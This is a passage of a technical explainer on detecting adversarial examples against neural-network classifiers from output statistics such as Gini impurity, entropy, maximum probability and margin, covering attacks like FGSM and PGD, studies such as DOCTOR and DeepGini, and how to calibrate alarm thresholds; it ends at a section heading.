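# Detecting adversarial examples with Gini impurity, entropy and other statistics of a classifier's output, alone and in combination

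## Adversarial examples and what a classifier's output reveals about them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. In the textbook case, faint noise added to a photograph of a stop sign makes the classifier label it "speed limit", though a driver would still see a stop sign. Images have had most of the attention, but *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021), a survey of detectors, also lists attacks on text, speech recognition, cybersecurity and medical imaging.

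One way to detect an adversarial example is to look at the classifier's output. The classifier assigns a probability to every possible label, and statistics such as Gini impurity, entropy and maximum probability each summarize in one number whether the probability is concentrated on one label or spread over several. A detector computes one of these statistics for each input and flags the input if the value is more typical of adversarial examples than of ordinary data. How well this works depends heavily on how the attacker made the input.

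### Logits, softmax and the output distribution

A neural-network classifier reaches its label in two steps. Its layers first compute one raw score per class, the logits, which can be any real numbers. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_k$ into the output distribution, a set of probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier distinguishes three road signs and returns the logits 5 for "stop", 2 for "speed limit" and 1 for "yield". Their exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 158.5. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, so the predicted class is "stop".

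The exponential turns a modest lead in logits into a much larger lead in probability, because adding 1 to a logit multiplies that class's odds against each other class by about 2.7. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, pointed to this as a source of unwarranted confidence. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave its chosen digit a probability of 91% on average. The 93.6% above is therefore not a reliable estimate of the chance that the classifier is right. But Hendrycks and Gimpel also found that right answers tend to have higher maximum probabilities than wrong ones, across images, text and speech, and a detector needs only that ordering, not accurate probabilities.

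### How large a change the attacker may make

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) defines an adversarial example as an altered input that a machine classifier labels differently from the original, while a human classifier gives both the same label and perceives a distance between them that is below a set threshold. Experiments rarely include a human, so experimenters replace perceived distance with a simpler measure and cap it at a value called the attack budget.

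Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe three widely used distances for images. $L_0$ counts the pixels that changed, $L_2$ is the Euclidean length of the change, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, each between 0 and 1. If every value shifts by 0.01, all 1,024 pixels change, the $L_2$ distance is about 0.55, and the $L_\infty$ distance is 0.01. If instead one black pixel turns white, the three distances are 1, 1.73 and 1. A budget therefore means little unless it specifies which distance it limits. Text has no such natural measure, so attackers check instead that the altered sentence keeps its grammar and meaning.

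*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that a shift of 0.01 can matter because many tiny changes add up. If a logit depends roughly linearly on $n$ input values with weights of average size $m$, an attacker who shifts every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the logit will raise it by about $\epsilon m n$. With 3,072 values, an average weight size of 0.1 and a shift of 0.01, the logit rises by about 3.07. In the road-sign example, "speed limit" trailed "stop" by 3, so this is just enough to change the label if the other two logits stay the same.

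### What the attacker knows and wants

A white-box attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its weights, and can compute gradients, which show how each input value affects the output. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Aldahdooh and colleagues add a grey-box attacker, who has the training data but not the model. This attacker trains a substitute model and attacks it instead, because adversarial examples made for one model often fool another. Researchers call any of these attacks adaptive if the attacker also uses knowledge of the detector to build it.

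Attacks also differ in their goals. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. Targeted attacks tend to need larger changes to the input and to fail more often.

### Where each attack stops

For a detector that reads the output distribution, the most important property of an attack is whether it stops once the label changes or keeps raising the wrong class's probability. Attacks that search for the smallest sufficient change stop early, while attacks that try to make the classifier as wrong as possible within a fixed limit on the perturbation usually continue.

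The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step. It computes the gradient of the classifier's loss, a measure of error that grows as the true class's probability falls, and moves every input value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $J$ is the loss, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $y$ the true label. The formula doesn't check whether the predicted label has changed, so the step can land far inside the wrong class's region. On handwritten digits with $\epsilon = 0.25$, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Some later experimenters run FGSM differently. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, searched for the smallest $\epsilon$ that still fooled the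 model, which leaves the input close to the boundary. The name "FGSM" in a table of results therefore doesn't show which kind of example the detector was tested on.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the gradient step many times, moving the input back inside the budget after each step if it has gone outside. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from random points near the original input and found that the loss rose and then levelled off. The attack continues well after the label changes, because the loss keeps growing as the true class's probability falls towards zero. The basic iterative method (BIM) is nearly the same attack, but it starts from the original input.

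DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), treats the classifier as if it were linear around the current input, takes the shortest step to the nearest decision boundary (the surface where two classes tie), and repeats until the label changes. Because these steps can end exactly on the boundary, Moosavi-Dezfooli et al. enlarge the total change to the input by 2% to cross it.

The Carlini-Wagner attack also looks for a small change, but with a dial for confidence. It minimises the size of the change plus a weighted penalty,

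$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

where $Z$ stands for the logits and $t$ for the target class. The penalty falls until the target's logit leads every other by $\kappa$, and after that a larger lead brings no benefit. Carlini and Wagner set $\kappa$ to 0 for their own attacks, which puts the result right at the boundary. Set it to 5, and the wrong class must become about 148 times as probable as its nearest rival.

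Query-based attacks are black-box attacks that choose their changes to an image using the model's responses to repeated queries. Some use the returned probabilities. The Square Attack tries random square patches within a perturbation budget and keeps those that help, so it can continue to widen the wrong class's lead for as long as it runs. Other attacks use only the predicted label. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, often pure noise, and moves along the decision boundary towards the original image to shrink the change, so by design it ends near the boundary.

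### The intuition, and the trouble with it

In the road sign example, the shift of 0.01 changes the logits to 5, 5.07 and 1, which gives an output distribution of 47.8% "stop", 51.3% "speed limit" and 0.9% "yield". The clean input had 93.6% on one class. An input that an attacker has pushed just over a boundary should leave the classifier split between two labels, which raises any measure of spread. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) made this argument in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*. They wrote that if the attacker stops changing the image when the predicted class reaches about 50%, the result is often easy to tell from clean data, where the maximum probability is usually higher.

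The attacker can also double the shift to 0.02, which raises the "speed limit" logit to 8.14 and the probability of that wrong label to 95.8%. This is higher than the probability the classifier gave the correct label on the clean image, and a score that increases with the spread of the probabilities ranks the attacked image as safer than the clean one.

The same rise and fall appears in real networks, which are not linear. *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) traces entropy and other uncertainty measures on a sample image as the budget of a BIM attack grows. The measures are near their peak when the model starts to misclassify the image, then fall as it becomes more confident in the wrong class. A single image illustrates the mechanism but is little evidence of how often it occurs.

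The attacker's objective matters as well as the budget. Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022), in *MEAD*, trained a small classifier on two overlapping clouds of points and attacked it using PGD with two different objectives. Points altered to raise the usual loss landed in the opposite class's region, while points altered to raise Gini impurity gathered where the classifier was most uncertain, which is the region an output score is meant to flag.

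Making a classifier confident in the wrong class can require a larger change to an image. When Hendrycks and Gimpel forced their adversarial images to have output distributions typical of clean data, the $L_2$ size of the change more than doubled. The usual attacks on text classifiers swap words or characters until the prediction changes, and then stop. Yin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ADDMU*, continued the search until the wrong class reached a set probability, which was 0.9 on three of their four data sets. On one set of sentences, human raters judged that the prolonged attacks preserved meaning almost as well as the ordinary ones (3.90 against 3.96 out of 5). Detectors that had done well on the ordinary attacks did much worse on the prolonged ones, which suggests that they had been detecting closeness to a decision boundary.

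### Counting hits and false alarms

The detection rate is the share of successful adversarial examples that the detector flags. An altered input that still gets the right label is a failed attack, so it isn't counted. The false alarm rate is the share of clean inputs that the detector flags. Both rates depend on the threshold at which the detector flags an input.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random adversarial example gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean input. Suppose three clean inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two adversarial examples score 0.5 and 0.9. The adversarial example scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one adversarial and one clean input, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. With a threshold of 0.4, the detector catches both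 adversarial examples and flags one of the three clean inputs. With a threshold of 0.7, it flags no clean inputs but misses one adversarial example.

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, the score tends to rank attacks as safer than clean data, as in the road-sign example with the doubled shift. A builder who knew that only such attacks were coming could reverse the score and detect them well, but the reversed score would miss attacks that stop at the decision boundary.

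### Detection among the defences

The most direct defence is to make the classifier harder to fool. Adversarial training does this by generating attacks during training and teaching the model to label them correctly. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues used it to reach 89% accuracy on handwritten digits against the strongest attacks they tried, but only 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Other defences clean the input before classifying it, for example by removing noise, but this can add new distortions. Still others hide the gradients that white-box attackers use. One of these, defensive distillation, had appeared to cut attack success from 95% to 0.5%, until Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded against it on every image they tried. Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism covers all attacks.

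Detection has the smaller aim of letting a system refuse to act on a wrong label, without recovering the right one. *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) suggests that in a semi-autonomous vehicle, an alarm could switch off autonomous operation and call for a human. A detector can also be used with a classifier that has already been hardened.

Detectors based on output scores take the least work to build. They need no retraining, second network or collection of attacks to learn from, although choosing a threshold still takes some clean data. The classifier already computes its probabilities in one forward pass (a single run of the input through the network), and the score adds a line of arithmetic. Methods that check whether the answer holds when the input is altered must run the network again for each altered copy. Kalita and Singh (2026) report in *When Does Perturbation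 Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* that one such method takes 8 to 15 times as much computation as maximum probability.

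## Choosing and computing the score

The usual scores for a detector that uses the output distribution are Gini impurity, entropy, maximum probability and the margin between the top two classes. All four rank inputs by suspicion in the same order when there are two classes, so the choice between them doesn't matter, but their rankings can differ when there are three or more.

### What each score measures

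Write $p_1, \dots, p_k$ for the probabilities of the $k$ classes. Gini impurity is one minus the sum of their squares:

$$G = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

The Gini impurity $G$ is the probability that two labels drawn independently from the output distribution differ. Both labels are class $i$ with probability $p_i^2$, so they match with probability $\sum_i p_i^2$, and $G = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$. If the classifier is certain, $G$ is 0. If it gives two classes 90% and 10%, $G$ is 0.18. The maximum is $1 - 1/k$, when all $k$ classes are equally likely.

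The maximum probability, $m$, is the probability of the predicted class. A detector can use $1 - m$ as its score, so that a higher score is more suspicious. $1 - m$ is the chance that a label drawn from the output distribution differs from the prediction.

Entropy is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$. With natural logarithms it is measured in nats and ranges from 0, when one class has probability 1, to $\log k$, when all $k$ classes are equally likely. Impurity can be written similarly, as $\sum_i p_i(1 - p_i)$. Both are weighted sums of the class probabilities, with weight $1 - p_i$ for impurity and $-\log p_i$ for entropy. The two weights are nearly equal when $p_i$ is close to 1. For unlikely classes, the impurity weight never exceeds 1, while the entropy weight is 4.6 at a probability of 1% and keeps growing as the probability falls. Entropy therefore depends more than impurity does on how many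 unlikely classes share the leftover probability.

The margin is the probability of the top class minus that of the runner-up. A small margin is suspicious because it means the classifier almost chose another label.

A fifth option is to measure how far the output distribution is from uniform. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which here works out as

$$\sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{1/k} = \log k - H$$

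The KL divergence from the output to the uniform distribution equals $\log k - H$, where $H$ is the entropy, so for a fixed number of classes $k$ it simply reverses the ranking by entropy. The squared distance from uniform, $\sum_i (p_i - 1/k)^2$, equals $1 - 1/k - G$ and likewise reverses the ranking by Gini impurity $G$. The KL divergence from the uniform distribution to the output is a different score, and it is sensitive to tiny probabilities. If an output of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% changes so that one of the 1% classes falls to one in a million and the top class gains the difference, this divergence rises from 2.08 to 4.38, while entropy falls by only 0.06.

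Some detectors use other names for the same ranking. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), which compares ways to spot inputs unlike the training data, includes collision entropy, $-\log \sum_i p_i^2$. Since this is $-\log(1 - G)$, it always ranks inputs exactly as impurity does. It belongs to a family, the Rényi entropies,

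$$H_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha} \log \sum_i p_i^\alpha$$

which approach Shannon entropy as $\alpha$ nears 1, equal collision entropy at $\alpha = 2$, and approach $-\log m$ as $\alpha$ grows without limit. A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to the largest probabilities. In this sense impurity sits between entropy and maximum probability.

### Two classes, one ranking

With two classes, the probabilities are $m$ and $1 - m$, so $m$ determines every score. The margin is $2m - 1$ and the impurity is $2m(1 - m)$. As $m$ rises from one half to 1, the margin strictly increases while impurity and entropy strictly decrease. All three scores therefore rank inputs in the same order from most to least confident, and give the same AUROC.

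The scores still have different values, so each needs its own threshold. If $\delta$ is the margin, impurity is exactly $(1 - \delta^2)/2$. *Semi-Supervised Mixture Models under the Concept of Missing at Radom* (2026) approximates entropy with a similar formula, $\log 2 - \delta^2/2$. This approximation works well near a tie but not for confident predictions. At $\delta = 1$, it gives 0.19, while the true entropy is 0.

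### Where the scores disagree

Three possible outputs of a four-class classifier are a confident one, one split between two classes, and one with a clear favourite and the remaining probability spread evenly over the other classes.

| Output distribution | Maximum probability | Margin | Impurity | Entropy (nats) | Divergence from uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident: (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.059 | 0.168 | 1.219 |
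| Split: (0.52, 0.46, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.518 | 0.789 | 0.597 |
| Spread: (0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15) | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.630 | 1.183 | 0.204 |

All the scores rank the confident output as the least suspicious. Maximum probability and the margin rank the split output as the most suspicious, while impurity and entropy rank the spread output as the most suspicious. In the Rényi family, the order of the split and spread outputs reverses between $\alpha = 6$ and $\alpha = 7$.

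The split output resembles the result of an attack that stops just past a decision boundary. The margin between the top two classes is then close to zero whatever the probabilities of the other classes, so it is the most direct measure of closeness to a boundary. Impurity and entropy would be higher than for the split output on a clean image that leaves the classifier undecided among many classes. The margin is therefore worth trying against such attacks, though the gain depends on how many clean images are also close to a boundary.

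### How far impurity can stray from maximum probability

For a given maximum probability $m$, impurity can only vary within a limited range. The other classes share the remaining $1 - m$, and the impurity is

$$G = 1 - m^2 - \sum_{\text{other } i} p_i^2$$

It is lowest when the sum on the right is largest, which happens when a single rival holds all of the remainder. If $m$ is at least one half, this is possible, and the sum is $(1 - m)^2$. It is highest when the other $k - 1$ classes have equal shares, which makes the sum $(1 - m)^2/(k - 1)$. So for $m \geq 1/2$,

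$$2m(1 - m) \;\leq\; G \;\leq\; 1 - m^2 - \frac{(1 - m)^2}{k - 1}$$

At $m = 0.55$ with four classes, impurity can be anything from 0.495 to 0.630, and the spread output is at the top of this range. (If $m$ is below one half, no single rival can hold the whole remainder, since it would then beat the predicted class. The lower bound still holds but is out of reach.)

The range narrows quickly as $m$ approaches 1. With $r = 1 - m$, the lower bound is $2r - 2r^2$ and the upper bound is below $2r - r^2$, so impurity is very nearly $2(1 - m)$. At $m = 0.99$ it must lie between 0.0198 and 0.0199. Near that level, impurity and maximum probability can rank two inputs differently only if the inputs' maximum probabilities differ by less than about 0.00005.

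The margin and entropy also approach their safe extremes as $m$ nears 1, but their ranking of inputs stays sensitive to the other class probabilities until $m$ is closer to 1. With 1,000 classes and $m = 0.99$, entropy can be anywhere from 0.056 to 0.125 nats, depending on how the last 1% is divided. This variation matters little when an attacker raises the wrong class's probability to 99.9%. With ten classes, impurity is then below 0.002, the margin is at least 0.998, and entropy is at most about 0.010 nats out of a possible 2.303. Such an input looks safe by every score, so switching scores can't solve the problem of confident attacks.

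### Temperature and rounding

Many systems adjust the logits before computing probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number $T$:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ above 1 flattens the output distribution, and a $T$ between 0 and 1 sharpens it. The predicted class stays the same because the order of the logits doesn't change. Engineers usually choose $T$ so that the classifier's confidence matches its accuracy on average.

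It's tempting to conclude that the order of the inputs stays the same too, and Kalita and Singh state that temperature scaling leaves the ranking by maximum probability unchanged. That is true for two classes, where $m$ depends only on the gap between the two logits. With three or more it is false, as the split and spread outputs show:

| Temperature | Maximum probability, split | Maximum probability, spread | Impurity, split | Impurity, spread |
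|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.561 | 0.818 | 0.493 | 0.320 |
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.550 | 0.518 | 0.630 |
| 2 | 0.451 | 0.390 | 0.609 | 0.724 |

Going from $T = 1$ to $T = 2$ reverses the ranking by maximum probability, and going from 1 to 0.5 reverses the ranking by impurity. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives another four-class example, in which three images have a different order at each of the temperatures 0.3, 1 and 3. Kalita and Singh's results also show a small effect. On one data set, the AUROC for maximum probability is 0.950 before scaling and 0.951 after it, and it would not have changed if the ranking had stayed the same.

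The temperature $T$ controls how much the logits below the top two affect the scores. As $T$ approaches zero, all the scores rank inputs by the gap between the two highest logits. When $T$ is very large, maximum probability ranks them by the gap between the highest logit and the average logit, and impurity ranks them by the variance of the logits.

The effect of a moderate temperature can be too small to notice, as in Kalita and Singh's results, but a high temperature can make the score less accurate. In *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026), softmax confidence separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.841 at $T = 1$ and 0.789 at a temperature of about 15, averaged across ten training runs. A builder should fix the temperature before setting the threshold, and treat any later change to it as a new detector.

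Rounding can also change the ranking of inputs. Single-precision numbers just below 1 are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, so when the top logit is 18 above the second and the rest are much lower, the computer stores $m$ as exactly 1. Inputs with leads of 18 and 25 then tie at $1 - m = 0$. Adding up the probabilities of the other classes instead of subtracting $m$ from 1 avoids this. Entropy has a different problem, since the logarithm of a probability that has rounded to zero is infinite. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of when to trust image classifiers, avoids this by replacing any probability below $10^{-15}$ with $10^{-15}$ inside the logarithm.

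### DOCTOR: impurity as an estimate of error

Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021), in *DOCTOR*, tried to justify impurity from first principles. They wanted to decide whether to accept or reject a classifier's prediction on ordinary data, with no attacker involved. Let $\mathrm{Pe}$ be the true probability that the prediction for a given input is wrong. An optimal rule is to reject the prediction whenever $\mathrm{Pe}/(1 - \mathrm{Pe})$ is above some threshold. Nobody knows $\mathrm{Pe}$ in practice, so Granese and colleagues looked for a substitute they could compute from the classifier's output.

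Write $g = \sum_i p_i^2$, so that impurity is $1 - g$. They proved that

$$(1 - \sqrt{g}) - \Delta \;\leq\; \mathrm{Pe} \;\leq\; (1 - g) + \Delta$$

where $\Delta = 2\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, and $\mathrm{KL}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true class probabilities and the classifier's. The proof has two steps. First, $g$ is an average of the class probabilities, weighted by those same probabilities, so it can't exceed the largest of them, $m$. But $g$ also includes $m^2$ as one of its terms, so $\sqrt{g}$ is at least $m$. Together these give

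$$1 - \sqrt{g} \;\leq\; 1 - m \;\leq\; 1 - g$$

For the spread output above, the three values are 0.392, 0.45 and 0.630. The middle value, $1 - m$, is the probability of error if the classifier's probabilities are right. Since they may be wrong, the second step shows that $1 - m$ and $\mathrm{Pe}$ differ by at most $\Delta$.

This links impurity to error, but if anything it favours maximum probability over impurity, because $1 - m$ is within $\Delta$ of the true error probability with no further slack.

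The bound also gives no protection against attacks, because it depends on the classifier's probabilities being nearly right, and an attacker aims to make them wrong. In the road-sign example, the doubled shift left "stop" with a probability of 4.1%, although the sign was certainly a stop sign. The divergence is then 3.18 and $\Delta$ is about 5, which is useless as a bound on a probability, since a probability can't exceed 1. Pinsker's inequality, which the proof relies on, would allow a $\Delta$ a quarter as large, but that is still above 1.

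DOCTOR has two decision rules. One rejects a prediction if $(1 - g)/g > \gamma$, and the other if $(1 - m)/m > \gamma$. These are equivalent to thresholding the impurity, $1 - g$, and one minus the maximum probability, $1 - m$, at $\gamma/(1 + \gamma)$. With $\gamma = 1$, the impurity rule rejects the split and spread outputs, whose impurities are above one half, but the maximum-probability rule accepts both because each has a class with more than half the probability.

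Granese and colleagues considered two levels of access to the classifier. In the "totally black box" setting, the detector sees only the output probabilities. In the "partially black box" setting, it can also change the temperature and use gradients to alter the input slightly before scoring it. The alteration is a single step, like FGSM, in the direction that raises the score:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \log \frac{1 - g}{g}\right)$$

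They hoped that this would push right and wrong predictions further apart. They tested the rules on pretrained image and text classifiers, measuring how well each score separated wrong predictions from right ones. The AUROCs for images were:

| Data set | Maximum probability, outputs only | Impurity, outputs only | Impurity with the input step |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.938 | 0.940 | 0.952 |
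| CIFAR-100 | 0.869 | 0.870 | 0.882 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.849 | 0.849 | 0.861 |
| SVHN | 0.923 | 0.923 | 0.930 |

Impurity alone outperforms maximum probability by at most 0.002. The input step helped more. On CIFAR-10, with the threshold set to reject 95% of wrong predictions, it reduced the share of right predictions rejected from 17.9% to 13.9%. Some of that gain may come from tuning, because the experimenters tried 24 step sizes and 11 temperatures without separate validation data and reported settings that did well on average.

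With only two classes, impurity and maximum probability must rank inputs identically, so a gap between their AUROCs can't be real. Impurity seemed to have a larger advantage on text, scoring 0.844 against 0.837 for maximum probability on the IMDb film reviews, but those have only two classes, positive and negative. In a synthetic two-class problem, impurity scored 0.78 and maximum probability 0.70. Granese and colleagues concluded that maximum probability was discarding useful information there, but with two classes the larger probability determines the smaller one, so no information is lost.

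The most likely cause is the way AUROC was computed, using a grid of evenly spaced thresholds. The paper's appendix shows how much the result depends on the grid's size. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC for impurity was 0.698 with 10 thresholds and 0.937 with 10,000. DOCTOR's own maximum-probability rule got only 0.685 even on the finest grid, while plain maximum probability, which gives the same ranking, got 0.939. Confident predictions all have a ratio $(1 - m)/m$ close to zero, so an evenly spaced grid probably lumps most of them together. Computing AUROC from the ranks of the scores avoids the problem because it needs no grid.

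### DeepGini: which inputs to label first

Software testers came to use impurity for a different purpose, to decide which inputs to label first. A company may have many unlabelled inputs but only be able to afford to have people label some of them, so it would like to start with the ones the network gets wrong. In *DeepGini* (2020), Feng, Shi and colleagues proposed running the network on every input and sorting by impurity, highest first. They used the two-draws argument that the network is more likely to have made a mistake if two labels drawn from its output distribution are likely to differ. They also proved that impurity has a single peak, where all the classes are equally likely.

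Feng and colleagues experimented on four image data sets, with two networks for each. They compared their method with neuron-coverage methods, which adapt the software-testing idea of exercising as much of a program as possible. These methods give priority to inputs that activate many neurons, or neurons that earlier tests left inactive. Feng and colleagues also ran four attacks, FGSM, BIM, Carlini-Wagner and JSMA (which changes a small number of influential pixels), for 12 hours and mixed the resulting adversarial examples with the original test images.

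They measured success by the average percentage of faults detected (APFD), which is higher when the mistakes come earlier in the list. They rescaled it so that 1 is the best possible order and 0 the worst. The rescaled APFD equals the AUROC for separating wrong predictions from right ones. For example, suppose the two adversarial examples among the five inputs used earlier to explain AUROC are the network's only mistakes. They come first and third in the list, so their positions add up to 4. The best possible total is 3 and the worst is 9, so the rescaled APFD is $(9 - 4)/(9 - 3) = 5/6$, the same as the AUROC.

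Feng and colleagues tested impurity on a small network for handwritten digits. It scored 0.984 on the 10,000 original images, compared with 0.658 for the best coverage method, and sorting by impurity took less than half a second. When they added 39,705 adversarial examples, the score for impurity rose to 0.991 and the score for the best coverage method fell to 0.503. They also used the ranking to choose inputs for retraining the network.

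The figure of 0.991 looks like very strong evidence that impurity can detect the particular adversarial examples that Feng and colleagues generated, but the result can't be extended to every attack with the same name. About 80% of the mixed set was adversarial, so the figure is nearly an AUROC for detecting those examples. It is also an average over the four attacks, and if each supplied a quarter of the examples, none can have scored below 0.96. The network must then have classified even the BIM examples with low confidence, although BIM can keep going until the network is confident in the wrong class.

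### The replication

Feng and colleagues called entropy "almost equivalent" to impurity and preferred impurity because it is simpler, but they didn't compare the two. Weiss and Tonella (2022) compared them, along with maximum probability and the margin, in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*. They rewrote the code from scratch and trained 100 networks for each of four data sets to average out random variation between training runs.

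They also replaced the adversarial examples with corrupted inputs, such as blurred or noisy images and text with typing errors. Their reason was that most attacks change the input just enough to produce a wrong label, which gives output-based scores an unfair advantage over neuron-based methods. Corrupted inputs are also closer to what a deployed system will receive.

Impurity again beat neuron coverage, but it did not beat the simpler scores. The average APFDs, in percent, were:

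| Test set | Impurity | Maximum probability | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, original | 98.22 | 98.22 | 98.21 | 98.20 |
| Handwritten digits, with corrupted images | 87.80 | 88.09 | 88.61 | 87.27 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), original | 86.35 | 86.42 | 86.28 | 86.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST, with corrupted images | 72.36 | 72.26 | 71.80 | 72.47 |
| CIFAR-10, original | 70.89 | 70.81 | 70.55 | 70.97 |
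| CIFAR-10, with corrupted images | 68.90 | 68.79 | 68.47 | 69.03 |
| IMDb reviews, original | 73.52 | 73.52 | 73.52 | 73.52 |
| IMDb reviews, with corrupted text | 68.93 | 68.93 | 68.93 | 68.93 |

The largest gap is on corrupted digits, where the margin is 1.34 percentage points ahead of entropy, but entropy is ahead on corrupted clothing. Weiss and Tonella found no statistically significant differences among these scores. The IMDb rows are identical to the last digit, as they must be with two classes. This is a useful check on the code, and the DOCTOR experiments would have failed it.

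Newer work has mostly confirmed this. *MetaSel* (2025), which concerns choosing test inputs for fine-tuned networks, cites Weiss and Tonella's result and uses impurity, the margin and maximum probability as baselines. It describes impurity as the best in most scenarios but notes that the margin sometimes does better. In a broader comparison, Kalita and Singh (2026) put simple classifiers on top of four pretrained image networks and tested them on four data sets. The average AUROCs for spotting errors were 0.876 for maximum probability, 0.874 for the margin between the top two logits and 0.870 for entropy. Entropy did best of the three on the retinal scans and worst on the other data sets. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, with a different group of networks, maximum probability scored 0.835, DOCTOR 0.836 and entropy 0.837.

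The choice of score hardly matters for predicting ordinary errors. Maximum probability is the sensible default because it is the simplest, and anyone who proposes a more elaborate score should show that it does better.

### Predicting errors is not detecting attacks

Nearly all of this evidence comes from ordinary mistakes and may not carry over to attacks. Most mistakes on clean data happen because the input is hard to classify, such as a blurred photograph or a digit that could be a 4 or a 9. The classifier's output tends to be uncertain for such inputs, and every score reflects that. An attacker may start with an easy input, and whether the output is uncertain after the input has been altered depends on where the attack stops.

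A score that detects wrong predictions on clean images well can fail to detect adversarial examples. In Kalita and Singh's results on 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, maximum probability separated wrong from right predictions on clean images with an AUROC of 0.920, but it separated PGD attacks with an $L_\infty$ budget of 2/255 from clean images with an AUROC of 0.370, which is worse than guessing. Weiss and Tonella dropped adversarial examples because these scores detect them too easily, but they also warn that adversarial examples easily fool maximum probability. Both statements can be true because they apply to different attacks.

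The tasks also differ in what counts as a success. Flagging a clean image that the classifier gets wrong is correct for an error predictor but a false alarm for an attack detector, since nobody has altered the image. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of clean images. A detector that flags exactly the other 5% predicts errors on clean images perfectly, but as an attack detector it has a false alarm rate of 5%.

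## Setting the alarm threshold and measuring the detector

A score becomes a detector once it has a threshold for raising an alarm. Defenders rarely know in advance which attacks they will face, so they usually set the threshold from clean data alone, at a level that keeps false alarms tolerable.

### Calibrating on clean inputs

The builder first collects clean inputs that resemble those the system will receive and were not used to train the classifier. Networks tend to be more confident on their training data than on new data, so a threshold set on training images would be too low and would cause too many false alarms on new images. The builder then computes the score for each held-out input and decides what share of false alarms to tolerate. *Revisiting Model's Uncertainty and Confidences for Adversarial Example Detection* (2021) allows up to 10%, while *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play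 Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) gives 2% as its example.

The threshold is then a quantile of the clean scores. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, use a version with a small correction for sample size. Sort the $n$ clean scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where $\alpha$ is the tolerated false alarm rate. The detector flags any input with a higher score. With 999 clean inputs and $\alpha = 5\%$, $k$ is 950. A new clean input from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible places in the ranking, and only the top 50 are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. The rule needs at least 19 clean inputs for a rate of 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. With fewer, $k$ is larger than $n$ and there is no such score.

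The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets, so the rate for any particular set can be higher or lower. Yun and colleagues measured this variation on CIFAR-10, using their own score for inconsistencies between a network's layers. For each calibration-set size, they drew 100 sets and counted false alarms on 5,000 other images. About one set in twenty gave a false-alarm rate above 8.3% with 100 calibration images, and above 6.2% with 1,000. Lower target rates need more calibration data because only the highest clean scores determine the threshold. At a target rate of 0.1% with 999 clean inputs, the threshold is the highest score in the sample, so one unusual image can change it a lot.

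The builder then freezes the threshold, and only afterwards runs the attacks.

### Testing on attacks that worked

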